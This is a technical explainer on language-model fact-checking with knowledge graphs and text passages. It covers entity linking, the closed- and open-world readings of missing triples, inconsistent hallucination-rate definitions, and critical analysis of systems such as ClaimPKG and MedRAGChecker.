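# Fact-checking with language models: evidence from knowledge graphs, text passages, or both

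## How a language model checks a claim against a graph or against text

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true. Current systems typically give a large language model the statement and some evidence, and ask for a judgement. The evidence usually comes from documents, such as Wikipedia articles or archived web pages. It can also come from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named relations between entities, and some systems use both. The choice of source determines what the model reads, how much it reads, and which mistakes are likely.

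The *claim* is the statement being checked. The *verifier* is the model that reads the claim with its evidence, and the *verdict* is the judgement it returns. Most work uses three verdicts: supported, refuted, and not enough information. The last two are easy to confuse. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and then checks it, allows its verifier to refute a claim only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim. If the claim gives a founding date of 1850 and the evidence gives 1920, the claim is refuted. If the evidence never mentions the founding, the verdict is "insufficient", the project's name for not enough information. Without this rule, a verifier may treat a missing fact as a contradiction and overcount false claims.

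Human annotators also need to avoid reading more into the evidence than it states. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) discusses the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. Under the guidelines, the preferred label was "not enough information", because she could hold both citizenships and the sentence does not rule that out. Most readers would instead call the claim refuted.

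### The library example

Take an invented claim: *The architect of the Riverside Library was born in Norway.* It never names the architect. Three facts settle it:

- (Riverside Library, architect, Ada Holm)
- (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Bergen)
- (Bergen, country, Norway)

Each line is a *triple*, one fact in the form (subject, relation, object). *DARE* (2026), a system for checking claims against graphs, uses the usual formal definition of a knowledge graph, G = (E, R, T), where E is the set of entities, R the set of relations, and T ⊆ E × R × E the set of triples. Verification is a function y = f(s, G) that maps a claim s and the graph G to a label y, which in *DARE* is either supported or refuted.

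A *hop* is one step along a triple, in either direction, so the library is three hops from Norway. The *k-hop neighbourhood* of an entity is every triple within k hops of it. The claim holds if, for some x and y, the graph contains the triples (Riverside Library, architect, x), (x, birthPlace, y) and (y, country, Norway). Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) treat real claims the same way in *FactKG*. "AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg" is supported if some x built the ship AIDAstella and is located in Papenburg.

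A graph may also come with a *schema*, which lists the types of entity and the types each relation can connect. Here *architect* would run from a building to a person, *birthPlace* from a person to a place, and *country* from a place to a country. The triple (Bergen, architect, Norway) breaks that schema. A false triple can still satisfy it, as (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Stockholm) does.

### What the verifier gets to read

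Text evidence comes in *passages*, short pieces of documents that many papers call chunks. Retrieval by word overlap scores each passage by the words it shares with the claim. The standard formula, BM25, weights the occurrences of each word and corrects for document length. Retrieval by embedding uses a model to turn the claim and every passage into vectors, then ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are in direction to the claim's. Many systems use both methods. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) merge the two rankings by scoring each passage as the sum of 1/(60 + r) over both lists, where r is the passage's rank in each list. A second model then reorders the candidates, and the verifier receives at most eight passages, with a combined limit of 16,000 characters.

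For the library claim, the useful evidence might look like this:

| What the verifier must learn | As a passage | As a triple |
|---|---|---|
| Who the architect is | "Ada Holm designed the Riverside Library, which opened in 1974." | (Riverside Library, architect, Ada Holm) |
| Where she was born | "Holm was born in Bergen, the daughter of a shipwright." | (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Bergen) |
| Which country that is in | "Bergen is a city on the west coast of Norway." | (Bergen, country, Norway) |

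A passage retriever would ideally return the passages in the middle column, but it may well not. The sentence about Bergen shares only one content word with the claim, "Norway". Suppose the collection also contains "The architect Lars Dahl, born in Norway, designed the Hillside Library." This sentence shares four content words with the claim but has no bearing on it, and a word-overlap ranking would probably put it above at least two of the three useful passages. Embeddings help with "architect" and "designed", which are close in meaning. They help less with Bergen, because the claim is linked to Bergen through a woman it does not mention. Pavlíček and colleagues make the same point with a claim about a founder of "Acme" supposedly born in France. Checking it takes three passages, and the last shares only the country's name with the claim. A system that searches again after reading the first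 results can look up which country the town is in.

A graph retriever starts by matching "Riverside Library" and "Norway" to entities, then collects triples around them. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) gives its verifier a numbered list of triples, one per line, with the relation's name inside an arrow from subject to object. The prompt tells the model to reason only from those lines and to cite them by number. The retriever takes every triple within one hop of the entities in the claim, which would miss part of the evidence about the library. The first triple includes the library and the last includes Norway, but the triple for Holm's birthplace includes neither. The verifier would receive the first and last triples without the middle one, along with whatever else the graph records about Norway. Searching more hops out would retrieve the missing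 triple, but the number of triples can grow very quickly. *DARE* also starts from adjacent triples, but filters them for relevance before passing them to the verifier.

A *hybrid system* uses both triples and passages. It can give both to one verifier, so that the triple about Bergen fills in for a passage the text search missed. Or it can score the claim against each source separately and combine the scores, as *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) does for medical answers.

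In much of the retrieval literature, "hybrid" means combining word overlap with embeddings, without a graph. Pavlíček and colleagues use the word that way. They also test a graph-assisted retriever, but it uses the graph only to propose candidate passages, and the verifier receives no triples. Neither system is hybrid in the sense used here.

### FEVER, FactKG and AVeriTeC

FEVER, one of three benchmarks commonly used in this field, has 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Other annotators then checked each claim against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages, chose one of the three verdicts, and marked the sentences that justified any verdict of supported or refuted.

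FactKG has 108,675 claims to check against DBpedia, a large knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. Each claim is either supported or refuted. Kim and colleagues produced many of the refuted claims by swapping an entity for another of the same type, or a relation for another that connects the same types of entity, such as *formerTeam* for *currentTeam*.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) has 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Its evidence consists of questions with answers from the web, and it adds a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.

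Accuracy on one of these datasets is a poor guide to accuracy on another. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of each verdict, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 33%. Always giving the most common verdict scores about 51% on FactKG and 62% on AVeriTeC's test set, where the figure is higher because journalists mostly pick false claims to investigate.

A bigger difference is where the claims come from. FactKG builds its supported claims from DBpedia triples, so the graph always contains the evidence for them. It may not contain the evidence for a claim in a political speech. Good results on FactKG are therefore evidence that a system can find and read triples that exist, but much weaker evidence that a graph would contain the triples a working fact-checker needs. The two-label format further hides this problem, because a system that finds nothing relevant must still label the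 claim as supported or refuted.

### Three ways to flood the context

People who say that graph evidence "floods the context" may mean any of three problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

**Evidence cut off at a length limit.** Every model reads a limited number of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text, and a system may drop what does not fit. BERT, a small language model that many fact-checking studies still train, reads at most 512 tokens. Upadhyay and colleagues found that about half of FactKG's inputs exceed this limit once the one-hop triples are written out. When they trained BERT on 9,645 claims and cut the overlong inputs at the limit, it scored 52.70% on the test set, barely better than always giving the same answer. It scored 73.48% when they trained it on the same claims with ten triples drawn at random from each neighbourhood.

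With all 86,367 training claims and the same cut-off, however, BERT reached 92.68%. Truncation therefore seems to have made the task much harder to learn mainly when there were few examples. Current large models accept far longer inputs than BERT, so their input limit is more often set by the designer. Such a limit can still exclude needed evidence. Under the eight-passage cap of Pavlíček and colleagues, a newly found passage can push out one that the verdict depends on.

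A **distractor** is a retrieved fact that does not bear on the claim. Distractors can make the verdict worse even when the right evidence is present and all the retrieved material fits in the model's input. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in fact-checking with text evidence, in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*. They placed the correct evidence at eleven positions within filler from Wikipedia's article on llamas, used four total lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

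Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew, but the position of the evidence also mattered a great deal. On FEVEROUS, a dataset related to FEVER that adds tables to the evidence, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored between 71% and 83%, depending on the prompt's length, when the evidence was in the middle of the prompt, but stayed between 83% and 84% when it was at the very start. Qwen3-32B was the steadiest model overall. Longer prompts did not always lower accuracy, since both Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at greater lengths.

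Llama trivia is also unusually easy to recognise as a distractor. A graph neighbourhood contains facts that are closely related to the claim but don't settle it, such as who designed the library's extension or where Ada Holm died. Upadhyay and colleagues report that graph evidence can mislead a verifier when it is very dense, or when the direction of a relation is unclear, as with "prime minister to" and "prime minister of". The filler experiment probably understates how much closely related facts can mislead models, at least those of the same strength.

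**Token use.** A long context uses more tokens even if the verifier handles it well. In the FactKG data, one triple takes about 13 tokens, so the three that settle the library claim would take about 40. An average one-hop neighbourhood in the training set has nearly 58 triples and takes about 760 tokens. Keeping ten triples cut the average in Upadhyay and colleagues' subset from roughly 780 tokens to between 130 and 160. But GPT-4.1-mini chose those ten and had to read candidate triples first, so the tokens used in that step offset part of the saving at the verifier.

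The comparison changes again when measured in model calls instead of tokens. In tests on small collections of hand-picked evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues found that a single search needed little more than one call per claim, while an agent that chose its own searches needed four to seven, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Papers on graph evidence often report that it lowers the "hallucination rate", but the term has no settled meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, trace two main senses. Earlier work on text generation used "hallucination" for output unfaithful to the source the model had received, while later work often uses it for output that is false about the world. If the evidence gives only Holm's birthplace and the verifier correctly adds that she studied in Oslo, the addition is a hallucination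 only in the older sense. Kim, Gal and colleagues also audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

The calculation varies as much as the definition. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30.

- Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall with no retrieval, divide wrong answers by all responses that are not fully correct. That gives 10/40, or 25%.
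- *KGHaluBench* (2026) has a measure that leaves abstentions out of the denominator. If all ten errors count as hallucinations, it gives 10/70, or 14%.
- Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, study question answering over a graph, which is a different task from fact-checking. They count an answer as hallucinated unless it matches the reference exactly or reaches a word-overlap score (F1) of 0.3. "I don't know" does neither, so the rate would be 40%.

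The model's behaviour is identical in all three cases. A report of a hallucination rate should therefore state the numerator and denominator, and in fact-checking it should also identify the checker. Ji and colleagues split each medical answer into separate claims and report the share that their checker labels as contradicted. When they replaced the checker's knowledge graph with one that covered more of the entities in those claims, the rate fell from 34.2% to 25.2%.

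## Linking a claim to the graph, and what happens when the graph is silent

Before a system can collect any triples, it must decide which entities in the graph a claim is about. Even a claim that contains two names, such as *The architect of the Riverside Library was born in Norway*, can be linked incorrectly in several ways, and the verifier usually cannot detect the error.

*Entity linking* matches the names in a claim to entities in the graph. *Relation matching* does the same for the phrases that connect those names.

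| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the names | Pick out "Riverside Library" and "Norway", and note that "the architect" is a person the claim leaves unnamed | The system ignores the unnamed person and looks for a triple that joins the library directly to Norway |
| Look up candidates | List every entity with a matching name | The graph has the building only under an older name, so the list is empty |
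| Choose one | Take the right Riverside Library, and Norway the country | The system takes a library of the same name in another city, or the town of Norway in Maine |
| Match the relations | Map "architect of" to *architect*, and "born in" to *birthPlace* followed by *country* | The system looks for (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Norway), which does not exist because the graph records her town |

Choosing the wrong library is the most dangerous of these mistakes because it produces real triples. If the other library has a Danish architect, the verifier will reason correctly from true facts to a wrong verdict. A type check would not catch the error, since both candidates are libraries. The other mistakes mostly produce no evidence, which looks the same as the result for a false claim.

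Ji and colleagues measured how often linking fails in medicine. Their annotators checked 100 claims that the system had matched to a triple in DRKG, a graph of drugs, genes and diseases built for finding new uses for existing drugs. The subject was right in 78% of cases, the object in 76% and the relation in 89.2%, so all three were right in between 43% and 76% of cases. The sample excludes claims for which the system found no triple. Linking may work better in other fields, because medical names are hard to match and this system matched them by spelling. But a checker that starts from the wrong triple this often has a serious problem before it does any reasoning.

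Much of the published work skips linking claims to the graph. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) notes that older methods often assume a single fact whose entities are already available in the graph. FactKG's test set also lists the entities for each claim, so most accuracy figures on it leave out linking errors.

### ClaimPKG: rewriting the claim as a rough graph

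Pham, Nguyen and Bui (2025), in *ClaimPKG*, do include the linking step. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to rewrite a claim as a *pseudo-subgraph*, a guess at the triples that would make the claim true. For the library claim it might write:

- Riverside Library || architect || unknown_0
- unknown_0 || birth place || Norway

The placeholder stands for the unnamed architect. To keep the model from inventing entities, the system stores every entity name in the graph in a *trie*, a tree in which each branch spells out a name token by token. When the model writes an entity name, it can choose only tokens that continue a branch. The system doesn't restrict how the model words relations. It keeps five versions of the rough graph for each claim, in case one of them misses something.

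The system then looks for real triples that resemble the rough ones. For each placeholder, it collects the direct neighbours of every named entity attached to that placeholder and gives each candidate e a score:

score(e) = Σ Sim(r_claim, r_graph)

The sum runs over the triples that join e to one of those named entities. Sim uses embeddings to compare the relation in the rough graph with the relation in the real triple. A candidate joined to both named entities adds to its score through each and tends to rank highest. The system keeps the three best triples for each named entity, and a large general model reads them and gives the verdict.

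A rough triple may also join two named entities directly. If the graph has no such triple, the system splits the rough triple in two with a new placeholder, which is how it finds evidence against a claim. In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, the claim is that Vedat Tek was the architect of 103 Colmore Row. DBpedia has no triple joining the two, but the split search finds the building's recorded architect, John Madin.

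This method would probably fail on the library claim. It scores only the direct neighbours of named entities, so, like a one-hop search, it would find the architect but not her birthplace. It suits claims in which one unnamed entity connects two named ones, such as FactKG's claim about the ship built by a company in Papenburg.

On 2,000 claims from FactKG's test set, Pham and colleagues report 84.64% accuracy with Llama-3.3-70B as the verifier and 85.22% with Qwen2.5-72B. The best earlier system in their comparison scored 76.65%, even though it received the correct entities in advance. Llama-3.3-70B scored 69.07% with no evidence.

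They also removed parts of the system one at a time, with Llama-3.3-70B as the verifier:

- Without the trie, 12.5% of the extracted entities failed the check for being in DBpedia, but accuracy fell by only two points. With the trie, "entity correctness" is 100% by construction. It means that the entity exists in the graph, and a link to the wrong Riverside Library would pass.
- With the small trained model replaced by Llama-3.3-70B and a few examples in the prompt, accuracy fell to 77.63%. As few as 100 training claims were enough for the small model to beat that.
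- Without the search for placeholders, accuracy fell to 65.08%, below the score of the same verifier with no evidence.

Accuracy fell most on claims such as "Meyer Werft had a parent company", from 84.20% to 51.25%, which is about chance. These claims name only one entity, so a system that cannot search for placeholders retrieves nothing. The same verifier scored 64.62% on this type of claim when it answered from memory. It presumably did worse here because it was prompted to judge from evidence and had none.

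### FactGenius: choosing from the graph's own relations

*FactGenius* (Gautam and Pop, 2024) takes the entities as given and focuses on relations. It lists the names of all relations within one hop of each entity and prompts Llama 3 to pick those that could help check the claim. For the library, the list might contain *architect*, *location* and *openingYear*, and Llama 3 should keep *architect*.

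Llama 3 sometimes returns a relation name that is not on the list. The system therefore compares each returned name with the real ones by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other, and keeps a real relation only if the similarity is above 90 on a 100-point scale. The threshold has to be high because *birthPlace* and *deathPlace* differ in only three letters out of ten. This "fuzzy matching" only corrects spelling, so Llama 3 still has to map "designed by" to *architect*.

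The model may also attach a correct relation to the wrong entity. In one example, the claim gives the asteroid 1097 Vicia a mass of 4.1 kg, and the dataset treats both the asteroid and the number as entities. If the model lists one of the asteroid's relations under "4.1", stage A, the first version of the check, discards it because it compares names entity by entity. Stage B recovers the relation by pooling the model's choices and comparing them with the relations of every entity. Pooling can't keep out irrelevant facts retrieved through the number, though. The sample prompt for this claim includes the mass of a different asteroid, which happens to be 4.1.

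The system reached 87% on FactKG with stage B and a trained RoBERTa classifier, a small model similar to BERT, and 84% with stage A. Both figures come from a reduced copy of DBpedia that keeps only the relations relevant to FactKG and so excludes many distractors. On the full graph, both versions scored 84%, and Gautam and Pop suspect that RoBERTa's 512-token limit cut off useful evidence.

These scores are not directly comparable with ClaimPKG's, because FactGenius did not have to find the entities and ran on the whole test set. FactGenius also searches only one hop from the entities, so it too would miss Ada Holm's birthplace.

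A more useful comparison is between two models given the same kind of evidence. Llama 3 scored 68% with no training on the task, while RoBERTa scored 87% after training on tens of thousands of FactKG claims. That training could have taught RoBERTa, among other things, what a missing triple means in that dataset.

### A missing triple does not refute a claim

Suppose the linking is correct but the graph has no birthplace for Ada Holm. On a *closed-world* reading, anything the graph leaves out is false, so she was not born in Norway. On an *open-world* reading, she may or may not have been. The closed-world reading makes sense for a complete record, such as an airline's list of its own flights, but little sense for DBpedia, which lacks many true facts.

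*A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) gives the standard formal version. Let O be the graph together with any rules about it, and let α be a statement. If O is consistent, α has exactly one of three statuses:

- *entailed* (O ⊨ α): α is true in every possible world that fits O
- *contradictory* (O ⊨ ¬α): α is true in none of them
- *undetermined*: α is true in some of these worlds and false in others

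These line up with the verdicts supported, refuted and not enough information. One consequence is that ordinary triples, without rules, never contradict anything. Suppose the graph contains (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Stockholm) and (Stockholm, country, Sweden). Most people would call the library claim refuted, but they would be assuming that a person has only one birthplace, a city lies in only one country, Norway and Sweden are different countries, and the library had no second architect. The first three assumptions are safe, but the last isn't, because many buildings have two architects. ClaimPKG's verifier relied on the same kind of assumption when it concluded from John Madin's name that Vedat Tek did not design 103 Colmore Row.

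A graph can include the missing information explicitly. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) covers negative statements ("Holm was not born in Norway"), statements that a list is complete, and statements of how many values exist. If the graph records that the library had exactly one architect and gives her name, a checker can safely reject any other name. The closed-world reading then applies only to the architect relation for that building.

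Fact-checking systems often treat a claim as false when it is only missing from the graph. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, discusses systems that score a claim by the paths between its entities, and criticizes the common practice of reading a missing path as evidence that the claim is false. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) makes the same point about empty query results. A system should return a verdict of refuted only if the claim is false, but an empty result can also mean that the graph is incomplete, that the system picked the wrong entity or that it searched for the wrong relation.

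### Why FactKG hides the problem

The closed-world reading works well on FactKG because Kim and colleagues built the dataset so that a missing triple nearly always means a false claim. Supported claims come from triples that exist in the graph. When they made a refuted claim by swapping in a new entity, they chose one more than four hops away from everything in the original claim. Two students reviewed 1,000 altered claims, and both judged 99.4% of them to be refuted.

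This gives systems a shortcut, because "refuted" is an excellent guess when two named entities are far apart in the graph, whatever the claim is about. The shortcut fails for claims with a swapped relation, where the entities are still neighbours. The baseline that Kim and colleagues built shows how little a failed search lowers scores on the dataset. When the baseline finds no path between two entities in the claim, it picks a path at random and passes that to the classifier.

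Claims about existence depend even more on the closed-world reading. To make a false one, Kim and colleagues kept the type of entity and changed the relation. The claim is labelled false because the graph has no such triple. But a real company may well have a parent company that DBpedia doesn't list, in which case the label would be wrong.

Pham and colleagues also tested ClaimPKG outside FactKG, still with DBpedia, on FEVEROUS and on HoVer, a set of claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. ClaimPKG labelled only 12.5% to 15.7% of the claims as supported and, because it had no third verdict, labelled the rest as refuted. Pham and colleagues could not tell which of the refuted claims were false and which were merely absent from DBpedia, and they left them out of the analysis. On the claims it labelled as supported, ClaimPKG beat the same language model working from memory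 by about four points on HoVer and under three on FEVEROUS. That is a decent result for the few claims that DBpedia covers, but it doesn't measure how well ClaimPKG handles the rest.

*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) criticises both FactKG and ClaimPKG for assuming that the graph contains the evidence. Its system searches the web when the graph doesn't.

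### MedRAGChecker: adding a graph score to a text score

A graph's *coverage* is the share of claims, or of the entity pairs in them, that the graph contains any information about. MedRAGChecker, by Ji and colleagues, is the best-known attempt in this literature to measure how coverage affects a checker.

The system checks long answers that medical language models write with the help of retrieved passages. A small model first splits each answer into claims written as triples, such as (Drug A, may cause, Side effect X). The relation includes any qualifications or negations, so "is not recommended for" is one relation. A group of small medical models, trained on labels from GPT-4.1, then compares each claim with the passages and estimates the probabilities that it is entailed, neutral or contradicted. The text score, p, is the probability that the claim is entailed.

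Next, the system matches the claim to the graph and computes a graph score, s. It combines the two like this:

logit(P*) = β · logit(p) + (1 − β) · logit(s), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

P* is the final support score, and β sets how much the text counts. Ji and colleagues recommend β = 0.7 and treat a claim as supported if P* is at least 0.5. If the system can't match a claim to the graph, it uses the text score alone.

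They tested two graphs. DRKG covers 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, and BioPortal, a large collection of medical ontologies, has a reported coverage of 94.2%. For BioPortal they added a *gating rule* that uses the graph score only if s is below 0.3 and p is above 0.7, and otherwise keeps the text score. The rule is meant to limit the graph to cases where it clearly contradicts a high-confidence text result. It applied to 12.3% of the claims that the system could link to the graph.

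One of their examples is the claim that aspirin is recommended for fever in children with viral infections. This is dangerous advice, because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in such children. The retrieved text mentions the syndrome, but it also says that aspirin reduces fever, and the text checker gives the claim 0.93. Suppose the graph score is 0.05. Both conditions of the gate hold, so the system combines the scores:

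- logit(0.93) = 2.59 and logit(0.05) = −2.94
- 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × (−2.94) = 0.93
- converting back from the logit, P* = 0.72

The score has dropped, but the claim still counts as supported. At the recommended setting, only a graph score below about 0.0024 would change that. Ji and colleagues' illustration instead shows a final score of 0.20, with a graph value of −0.70. The formula cannot take a negative number, so the illustration must use a different calculation.

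### Did coverage make the difference?

The hallucination rates quoted earlier were 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal. The rate with text only was 29.2%, so DRKG appeared to increase hallucination and BioPortal to reduce it. Ji and colleagues attribute the nine-point gap between the graphs to coverage, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

This rate counts only "contradicted" labels, so a lower rate could mean either that the checker has stopped raising false alarms or that it has started to miss real errors.

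The averages also depend on one bad model. They don't match the main comparison, which covers three answer-writing models. The first two figures turn out to be the means of four models in a separate table, including PMC-LLaMA-13B, whose output breaks down completely on one of the datasets:

| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | Text and DRKG |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% |
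| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 57.3% | 73.4% |
| Mean of all four | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Mean without PMC-LLaMA-13B | 19.9% | 21.1% |

Without PMC-LLaMA-13B, the average harm from DRKG shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.3. Among the remaining models, DRKG halved the rate for Med-Qwen2-7B but nearly doubled it for Meditron3-8B. Coverage does not explain this difference well, because DRKG covers a similar share of the entity pairs in both models' claims.

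For the same three models, BioPortal's mean is 20.4% without the gate and 15.0% with it. The fair comparison with DRKG is the one without the gate, because DRKG had none. The difference is then 21.1% against 20.4%, which is less than a point. Most of BioPortal's advantage appears only once the gate is on. (Ji and colleagues' text puts the effect of the gate at 0.7 to 2.4 points, which doesn't fit these means.)

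The coverage figures may not be comparable either. The paper calls both "entity coverage", but DRKG's 62.7% is the average share of pairs in which it covers both entities. Its average for single entities is about 86%. If BioPortal's 94.2% counts single entities, the gap in coverage is much smaller than it looks.

Ji and colleagues' explanation for the extra contradictions also conflicts with their own scoring rule. They suggest that claims outside DRKG's coverage add weak signals to the combined score, but a claim that the system can't match to the graph keeps its text score, so it can't add a contradiction. The extra contradictions must come from claims that the system matched and then scored low.

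The scoring methods are a more likely explanation. For DRKG, the system uses TransE, which represents entities and relations as vectors and expects the subject plus the relation to land near the object. The plausibility is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the distance between that sum and the object. Since d is never negative, the plausibility can't exceed 0.5, even for a perfect match. The system also blends in a score for how well the names match, and it can rescale the result, but the initial score is biased against every claim. BioPortal's method is biased in favor of claims. It gives 0.9 if one entity appears among the other's listed properties, 0.8 if a link between ontologies joins them, and 0.2 to 0.7 if they share broader categories. As described, a drug that lists a disease as a *contraindication* gets the same 0.9 as a drug that lists it as an *indication*, so the score measures whether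 two things are related much more than whether the claim is true.

It also means that a low BioPortal score usually indicates missing information. Two entities that share few categories score about 0.2, which is low enough to pass the gate. The score then counts against the claim, as missing information does under the closed-world reading.

Finally, the gating rule as written can't explain the reported results. It uses the graph only when s is low and p is high, so the combined score is always lower than the text score. The system changes only the "entailed" score, not the "neutral" or "contradicted" scores. The rule could therefore turn some entailed claims into contradicted ones, but never the reverse. Yet the reported contradiction rate is lower with the gate than with text only, so something else in the system must be producing the improvement.

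The reported human judgements don't settle whether the new verdicts are better. Ji and colleagues collected 86 claims on which the text-only and BioPortal verdicts differed, and report that annotators agreed with the BioPortal verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. Two different verdicts can't both match the same human label, so these rates should add up to at most 100%. They add up to 133%, so they must describe some other set of claims. The annotators also had to judge from the passages alone, so they couldn't credit the graph for a fact missing from the passages.

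The breakdown by subject is more believable, although the groups are small. When the graph changed a verdict, it corrected 72% of the cases about drug side effects and 68% of those about treatments, but only 51% of those about genes and diseases. For general lifestyle advice, it made the verdict worse in 23% of cases. A graph of drug facts seems useful for checking claims about drugs. For claims on other subjects, the system would do better to ignore a low score than to count it against the claim.

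## What a schema check lets in and what it misses

MedRAGChecker scores how plausible a triple is. A simpler *type check* tests only whether the triple joins the kinds of entity that the graph's schema allows. It usually needs no language model, takes very little computation and gives the same result every time. But a false triple can pass, and a true one can fail if the schema doesn't match the graph.

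### Domain, range, disjointness and SHACL

An *ontology* is a schema with formal axioms, and type checks mostly rely on three kinds. A *domain* axiom sets the type of a relation's subject, and a *range* axiom sets the type of its object. For *birthPlace*, these would be Person and Place. A *disjointness* axiom rules out anything belonging to both of two types, such as Person and Place.

The World Wide Web Consortium's *RDF 1.2 Schema* specification uses domain and range to describe which classes of thing a relation applies to, but they are not tests in themselves. Suppose an editor adds (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Lars Dahl). On the open-world reading, software that reasons with the ontology would infer from the range of birthPlace that Lars Dahl is a place. It would find a contradiction only if the graph also recorded him as a person and the ontology made persons and places disjoint.

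SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, tests the data as it stands. A *shape* selects certain entities, such as every person, and sets conditions on their triples. One condition might require every value of *birthPlace* to be a place, and another might allow at most one value. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft that updates the 2017 standard, takes the types from the graph. Bergen counts as a place if its type in the graph is place, or if its type is city and the graph lists cities as a kind of place. If Bergen has no type in the graph, the first condition fails.

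Here is how a strict check of this kind would treat four triples:

| Triple | True? | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Bergen) | Yes | Passes | Bergen is a place |
| (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Lars Dahl) | No | Fails | Dahl is a person |
| (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Stockholm) | No | Passes | Stockholm is a place |
| (Lars Dahl, birthPlace, Fjordvik) | Yes | Fails | The graph gives the village of Fjordvik no type |

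A limit of one birthplace per person would expose the Stockholm error only if the graph also had the triple for Bergen. Even then, the check would flag two birthplaces without showing which was wrong. If Stockholm had replaced Bergen, every triple from the library to Sweden would be well formed, and the verifier would probably refute a true claim.

A system can run schema checks when it adds triples to the graph, when it selects triples as evidence, or when it has an answer to check. The harm from a false alarm depends on the stage. If a check rejects a true triple while the system is building the graph, that triple is missing for every later claim, whereas a rejection during evidence selection affects only the claim being checked. A false alarm about a correct answer can lead the model to change it.

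### Adding triples to the graph

Many projects now build graphs by having a language model extract triples from documents. Putting the schema in the prompt seems to help. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) reports better extraction of entities and relations when its prompts define each type and state which types each relation connects. Worked examples can also help. In *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026), models extracted a graph close enough to the reference in 67.6% of cases with a few examples in the prompt, and in 36.0% without any.

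Neither result shows what happens when a system enforces the schema afterwards. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, measured this on 2,000 papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted triples, gave each entity a type and quoted the passage that supported each triple. The type check then looked up each combination of subject type, relation and object type in a list of 35 allowed combinations, with a few extra rules for commonly confused types. Two more filters followed:

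| Stage | Triples left | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 39,964 | 94.05% |
| Type check | 28,914 | 94.29% |
| Is the quoted passage in the paper? | 27,900 | 94.72% |
| Does the passage support the triple? | 23,327 | 98.96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the triples were correct, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 97.7% of a sample of 1,000. It also ran the last filter, which could have inflated the final figure. But the annotators accepted 99.0% of the sampled triples that passed every filter, so the figure looks sound.

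The type check removed more than a quarter of the triples but barely changed the share that were correct. The judge considered 93.4% of the 11,050 removed triples correct. By these counts, the check removed about 30% of the wrong triples and 27% of the right ones, so it was hardly better at finding errors than deleting triples at random. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the last filter, in which a model read the passage. That step cost about $3, compared with roughly $400 for extraction.

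The type check caught some real mistakes. For example, the climate model CESM2 uses CAM6 for its atmosphere, but an extractor might reverse the two and write (CAM6, hasComponent, CESM2). The schema rules this out because a component can't contain a whole model. But the check also rejected a correct triple stating that the model MRI-CGCM3 produces a wind variable, because the schema lets only a model's *components* produce variables.

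Acharya and colleagues argue that this check is meant to keep the graph consistent with its schema, and that the other filters are meant to correct errors. That is reasonable for a graph that people will query with fixed relation names. In fact-checking, however, each correct triple left out lowers the graph's coverage. A fact-checker might find no evidence for a later claim about MRI-CGCM3 and wind, and on the closed-world reading the claim would be refuted. *Wikontic* (2025), which builds graphs that follow Wikidata's ontology, avoids this by flagging triples that break the type rules but keeping them in the graph.

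Some papers report "ontology conformance", usually with the measure from Text2KGBench, a benchmark for extracting triples under a given ontology. *AutoOntic* (2026) points out that this measure tests only whether each relation's name is on the ontology's list. It ignores domain and range, so a triple that fails a type check, such as (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Lars Dahl), would still conform.

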